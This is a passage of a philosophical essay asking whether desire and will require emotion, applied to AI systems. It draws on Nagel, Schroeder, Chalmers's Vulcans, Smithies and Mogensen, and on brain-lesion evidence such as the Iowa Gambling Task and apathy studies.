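Rationalists about motivation deny that it must always start with a desire. Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is the best-known modern defence of this view. Suppose someone is moving to Rome next year, sees that they will need Italian then, and so signs up for a class now. A Humean will say that they must already have had some relevant desire, such as a general wish for their future to go well. Nagel agrees that they want to learn Italian, but thinks they want to because they recognised a reason to learn it. In this thin sense of "desire", which Mogensen also traces to Donald Davidson, people desire whatever they intentionally act to bring about.

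Humeans reply that two people can recognise the same reason to take the class and only one of them sign up, and that the two then seem to differ in what they desire. A rationalist can say instead that the person who doesn't sign up is irrational, like someone who accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion. Neither side has a decisive case.

But both sides allow that a desire of some sort accompanies every voluntary action. In this thin sense of desire, the premise that volition requires desire is uncontroversial and nearly trivial. It still matters for machines whether the desire or the recognition of a reason comes first. If new desires always grow out of old ones, a system that starts with none can never reason its way to one, so its builders or its training must supply the first. If Nagel is right, a system that could recognise reasons might acquire ends just by recognising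 them. Emotion has no role in either account.

Rationalists usually cite Immanuel Kant, who held that awareness of the moral law can move a person without any prior inclination. But he doesn't seem to have thought that an agent could act with no capacity for feeling at all. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers quotes a lecture in which Kant said that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would know everything "without being moved" by any of it. Kant also gave a place in moral motivation to respect, which he described as a feeling that reason itself produces.

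### Three theories of desire

The simplest theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Smith's account also relies mainly on these dispositions. One of his examples is a man who goes out of his way each day to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter. The man sincerely denies that he goes there to look at himself, but if somebody moved the mirrors to another stand, he would start buying his paper there. It seems right to say that he wants to see his reflection, although he feels no such desire.

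To desire an outcome under this theory, a machine would need states that work like beliefs about how to reach it, and a stable tendency to choose whatever those states indicate will lead to it. A coding agent that finds one library broken, tries another and keeps going until its tests pass probably meets that standard for its assigned goal. A company might meet it too. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, accepts that there are good reasons to take talk of what corporations want literally, and objects only to inferring from this that a corporation can be harmed or matters morally for its own sake.

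Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory, based on learning, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and defended it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Suppose a child wants her father's approval. When she sees or thinks that he approves, her brain produces a signal that strengthens whatever habits and connections led up to that moment. On Schroeder's theory, her desire consists in representing his approval in a way that drives this reward learning. Desires normally cause action and pleasure as well, but neither is essential to them. Schroeder explains pleasure as a sign that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected.

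On Schroeder's account, a machine that desires something would need to represent that state of affairs, and the representation would have to drive its learning. A human rater's score comes from outside the machine, so it doesn't obviously count, even though engineers call it a reward. A language model's parameters are also fixed in ordinary use, so nothing it represents changes them. Past learning might still have shaped the model, as a person can keep habits after losing the desire that formed them. Some people will find the learning requirement too strict, because we would still say that someone wanted their lunch if a drug stopped them from learning for an hour. Schroeder can answer that the drug blocks the desire's effects but leaves the underlying connection in place. That answer doesn't cover a model built never to learn in use, because it has no such connection to block.

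The third theory is the one that seems to support the emotion claim, because it makes affect part of desire. Mogensen's 2024 paper starts from a remark by George H. W. Bush, who said he "didn't want to" make a budget compromise with the Democrats but felt he had to. If desire were only a disposition to act, Bush would have contradicted himself, since he made the compromise voluntarily. So there must be another sense of "want", in which a person wants something only if the prospect appeals to them. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) similarly distinguishes a merely behavioural sense of wanting from a more robust one. Mogensen calls the two behavioural and attitudinal desire, and proposes that attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state directed at its object, or at least a disposition to have one.

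Mogensen's conclusion is too weak to support the emotion claim. He says that satisfying behavioural desires doesn't make a person better off, not that they aren't really desires. If we insist that desire requires affect, as it does in the attitudinal sense, then Bush's compromise looks like a voluntary action he had no desire to perform, which counts against the premise that volition requires desire. A defender can fairly reply that Bush was at least keen on a smaller deficit, which was the point of the compromise. To refute the claim, a critic needs an example of an agent whose ends don't appeal to it either.

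Mogensen also argues that affect can occur without consciousness. A driver who has lost control of their car may attend only to not crashing, and discover how frightened they were when the car stops and they notice their fingernails dug into the steering wheel. The experimental evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at people too briefly for them to see. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank, without changing how people said they felt. Critics suspect that the faces caused slight or brief conscious feelings that nobody reported. Even if they are wrong, the effects were weak, and nobody has produced anything like intense unconscious fear in a laboratory.

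If affect can be unconscious, a desire could require affect without being felt. The question for machines would then be whether they can have affect at all. Mogensen notes that several otherwise different theories of emotion involve the sensing of bodily states, such as a change in heart rate. On those theories, a language model with no body would lack affect, and a machine would need something like internal monitoring of its own apparent physical condition to have it. But he worries that such theories may describe how emotion works in animals and be too parochial to apply to machines. Other theorists of emotion already deny that the body is so central.

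### Weather watchers, and desire as felt pleasure

The strong version of the emotion claim needs a theory on which desire requires conscious feeling. Smithies argues for one in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, where to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. On this theory, a machine would need to be conscious, to imagine things, and to feel pleasure or displeasure at what it imagined. Being able to plan, however well, would not help it meet these conditions.

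Smithies specifies imagining the desired thing, rather than getting it, because people can lose a desire as soon as they learn that it will be satisfied. One of his characters would like to see an obscure sport again, but the appeal lies in not knowing whether she ever will. If she found out either way, she would lose interest. She is not disposed to feel pleased at the news that she will see the sport, yet she wants to see it and enjoys the thought of it.

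Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) gives an example of desire without action. It describes the weather watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the local weather. They think, feel and have desires, such as longing for the sun to come out, but they can't act and aren't even disposed to. If that description makes sense, a disposition to act isn't necessary for desire.

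Someone who holds the disposition theory can question whether Strawson's weather watchers, which have desires but no disposition to act, make sense. Perhaps we imagine a paralysed person who would walk out into the sunshine if they could, and so restore the disposition without noticing. They could also say that the weather watchers perform mental actions, such as turning their attention to a break in the clouds. Chalmers makes the related point that the weather watchers presumably have some motivation, since Strawson gives them desires and emotions. But if a creature feels delight at the thought of sunshine and misery at the thought of rain, it would be odd to say that it doesn't mind which it gets. Smithies adds that if the weather watchers came to believe that prayer could change the weather, their feelings would give them a reason to pray, whether or not anything in them could move them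 to do it.

The weather watchers count against one theory of desire, but they give the emotion claim little support. They have desire without volition, while the emotion claim requires that volition be impossible without desire. A machine that had rich feelings about the weather but no outputs wouldn't be acting of its own will.

Smithies also argues that his theory explains how we know what we want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine one and notice how you feel. If a desire were a disposition to act, you would have to infer your own desires from evidence, much as you infer other people's. Smith's newspaper buyer is a problem for this argument, because we sometimes learn what we want from what we do, and other people may work it out first.

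The theory also implies, surprisingly, that a person who enjoys a fantasy of leaving their family to live alone in the woods has a desire to do it. Smithies accepts this, but says the desire is far too weak to act on. That may be true of some daydreamers, but it seems strange to be committed to saying it of all of them.

### Whether a Vulcan can have reasons to act

Chalmers uses the term "philosophical Vulcan" for an agent whose ends don't appeal to it. The name comes from the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, an alien people who prize logic and learn to control their emotions. Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious and can see, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness, suffering or any other state with a good or bad character. They may still have goals such as advancing science or helping the people around them, because they judge these things to be important.

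Chalmers invented Vulcans, beings that can't feel pleasure or suffering, to test whether a being needs that capacity to matter morally, and he thinks it doesn't. He must answer the objection that a Vulcan has no desires and so has nothing at stake. He replies that Vulcans believe certain goals are worth pursuing and act when they think an action will serve those goals, so these beliefs play the role that desires ordinarily play. Vulcans have only desires that rest on a judgement of value, which he calls "Kantian", and none that rest on affect, which he calls "Humean", though he admits that the labels probably fit neither philosopher very well.

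Chalmers gives two reasons to think motivation without affect is possible. First, people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. Second, neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", which seem to depend on different systems in the brain, and argue that each can occur without the other. The neuroscientific evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Chalmers draws. Because it comes from people and animals that have both systems, it can show that a particular episode of wanting doesn't need liking, but not that a creature that had never been capable of liking anything would still have wants. Chalmers acknowledges this further step, and says only that it is hard to see why it should fail.

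No known person is a Vulcan. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings. Anhedonia, a symptom of depression, greatly reduces pleasure. Some researchers think that it reduces motivation at least as much, which is the opposite of what a Vulcan is supposed to illustrate. (Patients who lose motivation after brain damage are better evidence on this point.)

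Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that it's easy to imagine a Vulcan wrongly. We may take away the pleasures of food and warmth but forget that people also take pleasure in facts. He adapts an example of an injured motorcyclist given so much anaesthetic that he can't feel any sensations but is still pleased that he survived. A Vulcan couldn't feel even that pleasure. We may also leave in the feelings that belong to desire itself, such as the attraction of a goal or disappointment at failing. Or we may imagine somebody like Spock, who has less feeling than most people but still has some. A Vulcan scientist whose experiment works after ten years of failure must feel exactly as she would have if it had failed again.

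This warning is useful and probably explains some of the Vulcan's appeal, but it doesn't show that the Vulcan is impossible. Once we take out all the pleasure, we still have a creature that believes science is important, makes plans because of that belief, and changes them when they don't work. Whether that counts as a desire depends on the theory of desire.

| Theory of desire | Does the weather watcher want sunshine? | Does the Vulcan want to advance science? |
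|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | No | Yes |
| A representation that drives reward learning | Only if thoughts of sunshine drive its learning | Only if thoughts of progress drive its learning |
| Affect, felt or not (Mogensen's attitudinal desire) | Yes | Only if it has affect that it doesn't feel |
| A disposition to feel pleasure (Smithies) | Yes | No |

Smithies thinks the Vulcan has no reason to do anything, so denying that it has desires is more than a choice of words. His argument uses a character that Warren Quinn invented in 1993, a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he takes no pleasure in turning radios on. His state explains why he does it but doesn't make it sensible, even from his own point of view. Smithies concludes that a mere tendency to pursue something gives an agent no reason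 to pursue it, and that the radio man has no reason because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on.

Quinn had a different diagnosis. He thought the radio man was missing a belief that turning on radios would lead to something good. On that diagnosis the Vulcan is in a much better position than the radio man, because the Vulcan does have such beliefs about science. Chalmers relies on this difference. (He is also more generous to the radio man, who he thinks does want the radios on and has at least some reason to turn them on, if not an especially good one.)

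Smithies replies that beliefs about value can't be the original source of justification for an action. An unjustified belief can't justify anything, and a justified one only passes on justification that must ultimately come from something other than a belief. A feeling of pleasure can be that source because we don't need a further reason to feel pleased. He also objects that Quinn's view requires too much thought, since small children and animals act sensibly on their desires without having beliefs about value.

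The point about children and animals is a good one, but it shows only that beliefs about value aren't necessary. The regress argument is less convincing because, as Chalmers says, one could argue in the same way that mathematical beliefs can never justify anything. Philosophers have standard answers to that problem, including beliefs that need no further support, intuitions, and the coherence of a whole set of beliefs. It isn't clear why these answers should be available for arithmetic but not for value. Mogensen similarly suggests that evaluative beliefs could be justified by perception, intuition or other people's testimony, and concludes that both affect and judgement can make an action intelligible. This seems the most reasonable view of the radio man, since he lacks both and having either would help make his action intelligible.

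Smithies's argument also concerns justification, and an agent can act of its own will without being justified. He stipulates that the radio man acts intentionally and not by reflex, since the man wouldn't press a button that he believed would set off a bomb. So on Smithies's theory, someone can do something intentionally without any desire to do it. This makes the theory hard to use in defense of the emotion claim, because although it makes desire depend on feeling, it also lets agents pursue goals without desire.

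The emotion claim might still hold for end-setting, the most demanding grade of volition. Perhaps nobody has an end of their own unless pursuing it makes sense to them, and the radio man's pursuit certainly makes no sense to him. But the claim would then depend on Smithies being right that only pleasure can make an end sensible, and the regress argument isn't strong enough to establish that.

### Motivating consciousness

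Luke Roelofs suggests a position between the two, which Chalmers and Smithies discuss. Roelofs holds that what matters morally is motivating consciousness, meaning conscious states that can rationally move their subject to act. Pleasure and pain are examples, and according to Chalmers, conscious evaluative beliefs may be too. Roelofs doesn't officially decide which kinds of consciousness can do this, so the position leaves open whether Vulcans qualify.

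Applied to desire, this would mean that an agent has to experience its end in some way, though not necessarily as pleasant. A Vulcan who is consciously struck by the importance of a cure for malaria would count as desiring it, but a machine that gave the cure the same priority in its plans and experienced nothing would not.

The position is easier to believe than Smithies's, but it isn't obvious how consciousness helps explain action. A philosophical zombie, a being that functions just as a person does but has no experience, would make the same plans as a person and carry them out for what look like the same reasons. Chalmers grants, at least for the sake of argument, that zombies can have Kantian desires, although he is inclined to think that they don't matter morally. If he is right to grant this, consciousness might determine whether an agent's desires matter without determining whether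 it has any, which is what the emotion claim is about.

Chalmers also thinks Roelofs's condition excludes too much. He imagines a pure thinker, with a rich conscious life of mathematics and philosophy but no senses, affect or motivation to act, and thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill one. He then considers the objection that a pure thinker must at least want to think.

### Whether reasoning needs a motive

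In *Emotion and Logic*, the philosopher McGinn develops that objection into an argument that a perfectly logical being must have emotions. Reasoning is something we do for a purpose, so it needs a motive. McGinn suggests the desire to arrive at the truth, the pleasure of reasoning well, or a love of logic. He thinks that Spock is either impossible or secretly emotional, since Spock enjoys science and chess. In McGinn's view, even a disembodied mind that did nothing but logic would feel a little interest and occasional frustration.

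One reply to McGinn's argument is that not all reasoning has a purpose. If you hear that every train this evening is cancelled, you realise that yours is too, whether or not you want to work it out. The argument is more plausible for deliberate reasoning. Somebody who spends an afternoon on a proof has to keep choosing what to try next, and something has to motivate them to continue. Chalmers considers a creature with only a brute disposition to think and no desire to, and isn't sure that such a creature is possible.

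Even if deliberate reasoning needs a motive, it doesn't follow that it needs an emotion. Pleasure and love are clearly affective, but the desire to arrive at the truth might be a Kantian desire, which rests on the judgement that truth is worth having. McGinn moves from motivation to emotion without arguing against that possibility, so he assumes what a defender of the emotion claim has to prove. He is much more persuasive about people, since it's hard to think of a working scientist who doesn't enjoy any of the work.

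McGinn also leaves machines out of his argument. When he raises the possibility of a completely unemotional logic machine, he answers that "a machine is not a man", and that he is asking about conscious living beings. So even if he is right about Spock, his conclusion doesn't extend to a program that searches for proofs. A language model produces long chains of reasoning because training made such chains likely. McGinn doubts that reasoning without intellectual emotions would be reasoning at all, and one could similarly object that the model isn't really reasoning because nothing in it wants to reach the truth. That objection is about the meaning of the word "reasoning", and doesn't affect whether the model can find a proof.

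### Autonomy without affect

Mogensen's 2025 paper contains the most careful description of an agent that governs itself and feels nothing good or bad. He calls her Artemis and says she might be an alien or a robot. She can reflect on what to do and act on the result. Her judgements about what is valuable and what she ought to do are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she knows enough about the world and her options to choose well. She also has the right kind of history, meaning roughly that nobody has manipulated her into her values. Mogensen takes these conditions to be sufficient for autonomy but doesn't say they are necessary, so he can accept that emotions contribute to autonomy in human beings.

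None of the conditions mentions affect. Mogensen then argues that Artemis could be autonomous without being a "welfare subject", a being whose life can go better or worse for it. Most theories of welfare require affect, he says, either because they define welfare as pleasure or happiness, or because the goods they list, such as loving relationships, involve positive emotion. These theories rest on the idea that something can be good for someone only if they have some feeling about it. On that view, nothing can be good for Artemis if she has no affect.

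The philosopher Dale Dorsey would reject the idea that valuing something requires affect. In his example, Stan is a successful city lawyer who judges that he would be better off in a small town near his family, but he is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the prospect. Stan still seems to value the move. Mogensen answers that the burnout is only masking a positive feeling. He asks us to imagine instead that Stan is full of energy, loves the noise of the city, and becomes glum whenever he visits the small town. Stan then seems mistaken about what would be good for him. This reply works for Stan, but it replaces his indifference with dislike, and Artemis doesn't dislike anything.

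The important step in Mogensen's claim about emotion is that autonomy doesn't require affect. The obvious objection would come from the Humean theory of motivation, but Mogensen points out that its best-known defenders, David Lewis and Smith, don't define desire by affect, and that Neil Sinhababu, who does, limits the theory to human psychology. Mogensen still thinks the radio man example shows that a bare tendency to act isn't enough for Artemis. He suggests that a single mental state could be both her belief that something is valuable and her desire for it. This would mean giving up the claim that no state is ever both a belief and a desire, but he says he knows of no Humean who makes that claim about every possible mind.

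Some theories of value judgement also seem to imply that making such judgements requires emotion. Non-cognitivists hold that to judge something good is to take up an attitude towards it rather than to describe it. Mogensen argues that this attitude need not be emotional, and gives the example of Allan Gibbard, for whom judging an action rational means accepting a norm that permits it, which is roughly a tendency to follow the norm and to endorse it sincerely in discussion. Other philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum, identify emotions with value judgements, but only with judgements of certain kinds, on certain subjects and made in certain ways. Artemis could make her value judgements differently, without emotion.

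Mogensen puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that Artemis must have affect, since he didn't mention affect in describing her. That's a reasonable way to argue about what autonomy means, but it's less helpful for working out whether anyone could build her. A description of a bridge may not mention steel, even if no other material would hold the weight. Someone could accept everything Mogensen says and still think that any real system complicated enough to meet his conditions would need functional emotions to decide what to attend to and when to stop deliberating. This is the weak version of the emotion claim, and it needs evidence from brains and machines rather than from definitions.

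Artemis might also have to be conscious, even if she doesn't need affect. Mogensen is more tentative about this, but he finds one argument for it persuasive. People with blindsight can guess correctly whether there is an object in part of their visual field, although they say they see nothing there. They don't seem justified in believing that the object is there, apparently because they have no experience of it. If beliefs about the world generally need conscious perception to justify them, a machine without consciousness couldn't be rational in the way that autonomy requires.

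The condition about history is probably the hardest one for a trained system to meet. One version that Mogensen mentions rules out values that control an agent's behaviour if the agent can't get rid of them and acquired them in a way that bypassed its control over its own mind. Training plausibly bypasses any control that a language model has, since the model can't consider the changes before the algorithm makes them. But the model could still meet this version of the condition if it can revise the values that training gave it, which is also what matters in Formosa and colleagues' comparison with an oppressive upbringing. It wouldn't have to feel anything to revise them.

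## What brain damage shows about emotion and will

If will depends on emotion, an injury that removes part of a person's emotional life should also weaken their ability to act of their own accord. Neurologists have described patients who seem to fit this prediction, and others who start almost nothing on their own although they keep some emotional reactions. Both kinds of patient are rare, and an injury seldom affects only one function.

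### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known case is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot and research papers call E.V.R. When Elliot was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of his brain, a region above the eye sockets and towards the midline. A book review in Psychiatric Times, *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, portrays Elliot as an intelligent and successful professional who came out of surgery impulsive, unemployable and emotionally cool.

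The patient's intelligence seemed intact. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he got a perfect score on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. He solved social and ethical problems described to him about as well as healthy people did. But outside the laboratory, he kept making choices that harmed him and didn't learn from them. He lost his savings in a business venture that others had warned him about, and his marriage broke down.

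*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) attributes such choices to a loss of emotion. Patients with this damage showed and felt little in situations that would once have moved them, and Damasio found no other deficit that explained their behaviour. His hypothesis describes how emotion normally helps people choose. Suppose someone lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the unpleasant bodily reaction it caused. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link brings the reaction back, either in the body itself or in the brain's map of the body. The reaction marks the loan as a bad option before the person has worked through the consequences, leaving fewer options to reason about.

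Damasio says people without these markers can still make decisions, but they have to compare many options and outcomes by logic alone, which makes them slow and prone to error. He also thinks a marker can bias a decision without the person noticing, and that many everyday decisions involve no feeling. So even if he is right, his patients support only the weak version of the emotion claim.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

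Bechara and colleagues designed a card game to reproduce Elliot's difficulties in the laboratory. The player gets four decks that look the same and a loan of $2,000 in play money, and tries to make as much profit as possible. The player turns over one card at a time and can switch decks at any point. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the player turns the card. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

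| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on every card than C and D, but after penalties they lose players an average of $25 a card, while C and D earn them $25. Players can't easily calculate these averages as they go. Healthy people with superior memories couldn't give net figures for the decks even when Bechara and colleagues asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties.

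Forty-four healthy people first sampled all the decks and often chose A and B, then gradually moved to C and D. Elliot and a group of similar patients, four men and two women, also sampled all the decks but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, even though several of them had memory problems. Elliot played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that, but he never improved.

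After a large penalty from one deck, the patients avoided it for a few turns, as healthy players did, and then returned to it. They also did badly in a version of the task with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, which suggests that they weren't simply greedy for large wins. Bechara and colleagues concluded that future consequences of any sort had little influence on them.

Damasio's main evidence that emotion was what the patients lacked came from electrodes on the players' skin. Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats slightly, so its conductance is a rough measure of arousal. Once healthy players had some experience of the game, their conductance rose in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no such rise, although their skin reacted normally when they lost money. Damasio interprets the early rise as a somatic marker that steers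 the player away from the deck.

In a 1997 experiment, the Iowa researchers also stopped ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), summarises the results. The healthy players seemed to start making good choices before they could explain the game. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This is the finding from these experiments most relevant to the will, because those patients knew what would serve their goal and didn't do it.

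### Whether the players relied on hunches

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players make good choices before they know why. The Iowa researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave half-formed beliefs out of their answers. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten more. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. Another 20 students answered the original questions. Because the bad decks look better early in the game, Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it fit the results the player had seen so far.

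Nearly all the students who were choosing well could also say which decks were better, and most gave figures that would justify the choice. More students could identify a good deck than chose one. Players' skin may therefore react because they know a deck is risky, in which case the reaction need not have guided them. Maia and McClelland claim to have shown that the game gives no reason to assume unconscious markers, but not to have ruled them out.

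Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without patients or skin measurements. They also argued, as Dunn and colleagues report, that the hypothesis is about emotion assisting thought, whether or not the person is aware of it. That fits what Damasio wrote in 1996, but it means giving up the most surprising Iowa result. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) found that immediate gains had led the students to make short-sighted choices, so healthy people, too, can know which deck is better and not choose it.

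Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients chose badly because they had trouble unlearning a habit. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty of $1,250, so a player has good reason to like it at the start. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer had this early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. The rearranged decks had the same long-run payoffs, so this result seriously undermines the idea that the patients can't take the future into account. In a simpler experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, touching one pattern on a screen earned points and touching another lost them, until the experimenters swapped the two. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could report the swap but kept responding in the old way.

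Dunn and colleagues also examined whether the marker has to come from the body. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating and heart rate, played better than healthy people. People with spinal cord injuries in the neck played normally. Damasio's supporters can reply that the brain simulated the missing reactions, or that signals still arrived by another route such as the facial muscles. Dunn and colleagues object that these replies make the theory almost impossible to refute.

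They also mention a patient with frontal damage, R.M.B., who did badly at the game despite normal emotional reactions to pictures. About a fifth of healthy adults also do badly, presumably without serious harm to their lives. Dunn and colleagues find reasonable evidence for the brain regions that Damasio proposed, but conclude that the hypothesis needs more support to remain tenable. A more recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects bodily feedback as an important source of emotion and disputes its role in decisions.

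Even if Damasio is right about the card game, it only measures which option people pick when an experimenter asks them to pick one. Damasio wrote in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning, so his initiative wasn't entirely normal. But Elliot also had plenty of goals and acted on them, often unwisely. He went into business and remarried against other people's advice.

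### Patients who act when told to

Other patients lose initiative. In abulia, from the Greek for lack of will, a person speaks little, answers slowly and begins few activities. Akinetic mutism is the extreme form, in which the patient is awake and may follow people with their eyes but hardly moves or speaks. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who entered this state after a stroke and later recovered. She said she hadn't talked because she had nothing to say, and her mind had been empty. She doesn't seem to have been trying to speak and failing.

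The French neurologist Dominique Laplane identified a related condition, which he called loss of psychic self-activation and others call auto-activation deficit. In 1984, he and his colleagues reported three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving. They did almost nothing when left to themselves, but could think and act when somebody prompted them.

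A later case report, *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, lists the main features of the condition as very little spontaneous speech or movement, a sense of mental emptiness, loss of interest and apparent emotional flatness. Prompting helps only for a time, and the lack of initiative usually persists for years. Some patients also develop behaviour that resembles compulsions, so they do start some actions, but these are hardly what people mean by acting of one's own will.

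On the grades of volition, these patients keep assigned pursuit and lose most of their initiative. Their condition therefore looks like better evidence for the emotion claim than Elliot's, provided they lost their initiative because they lost their emotions. Reviews of apathy disagree about whether this is the cause. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes such patients as usually emotionally flat and unable to feel pleasure, with weak and short-lived reactions to emotional situations. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* presents the opposite theory, that the condition spares emotional processing but weakens the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it.

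This is hard to settle by watching patients, since someone who never starts a conversation will look unemotional whatever they feel. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some people with less severe problems of initiation often talk about their goals and plans but lack the drive to begin. They meet the usual philosophical descriptions of having an end, and some may even find the prospect attractive, but they don't act on it.

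The loss of initiative can be selective. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues studied a patient known as PG after an infection had destroyed much of her prefrontal cortex on both sides. The only activities they saw her start by herself served an exaggerated urge to eat and play games. Strong urges evidently still moved her when little else did, which supports a link between urges and initiative, but the damage was too widespread to show which lost region mattered.

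### Squeezing for money

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested directly whether patients with auto-activation deficit could respond emotionally to a reward without acting on it. The patients had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In another, the patients decided how hard to squeeze, and the amount of money they could win depended on their force. The experimenters measured skin conductance to gauge the patients' emotional reaction to the money, and compared the results with those of people with Parkinson's disease, another basal ganglia disorder.

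The two groups followed the squeezing instructions equally well, and their skin reacted similarly to the sums on offer. The people with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder when more money was at stake, but those with auto-activation deficit did not, even though they seemed to register which sum was better and had the strength to earn it. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

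This is probably the best single piece of evidence against explaining lost initiative simply by lost emotion. But people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic themselves, so similar skin reactions in the two groups don't prove that either group's emotions were normal. Skin conductance is also a poor way to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal, as Dunn and colleagues point out about the card game, and it can't show that anyone felt anything.

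Depression appears to separate emotion from incentive in another way. In *Why Don't You Try Harder*, emotional arousal, whether positive or negative, made depressed patients squeeze harder, but the prospect of money did not. The patients still felt they had tried harder when more money was at stake. Emotion can therefore increase effort in people who respond poorly to rewards, and incentives seem to affect effort partly through a separate process.

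In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) used eye-movement tasks to study a profoundly apathetic patient with small injuries on both sides of the basal ganglia. Rewards had unusually little effect on the patient's responses until a drug acting on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, restored their influence. One patient can't establish a general rule, but the reversal shows that the injuries had not destroyed this patient's capacity to respond to rewards.

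In *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone-induced Parkinsonism*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017) studied people whose basal ganglia were damaged after they used a home-made stimulant. The patients had to decide whether a reward was worth the effort of earning it. They were less motivated by larger rewards than other people were, but no more deterred by effort, so their reluctance to act didn't come from finding everything too tiring.

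### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have separated wanting a reward from enjoying it, mainly in rats and mice. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so experimenters can estimate how much a rat likes a taste even if it doesn't seek out food. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they seemed to enjoy it as much as before.

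The opposite change also separates the two. Mice with a genetic alteration that leaves extra dopamine between their brain cells run faster towards a sweet reward, but don't seem to like the taste any more than ordinary mice do. Berridge calls the process that dopamine affects "wanting", and uses the quotation marks because he means the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, not a considered wish. A smoker who has sincerely decided to quit may feel that pull at the sight of a lighter.

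Something similar can happen in people without full awareness. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues flashed pictures of money too briefly for volunteers to report the amount, then had them squeeze a grip to win it. In *How the brain translates money into force*, they report that the volunteers squeezed harder for larger sums. But the volunteers all knew they were playing for money and had agreed to squeeze. The experiment shows that a reward's size can affect a person's effort without their being aware of it, but not that the will can work without feeling.

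Dopamine-driven wanting qualifies as a functional emotion, which supports the weak version of the emotion claim, but so would almost any mechanism that turns the value of an outcome into a tendency to pursue it. On Goldenberg and Gross's more demanding account, extra force on a hand grip is at best a small part of an emotion. On either account, the strong version gains little support, because Berridge's rats seemed to feel pleasure without pursuing rewards, and none of these experiments removed feeling and then found that initiative had gone too.

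### Recent work on apathy

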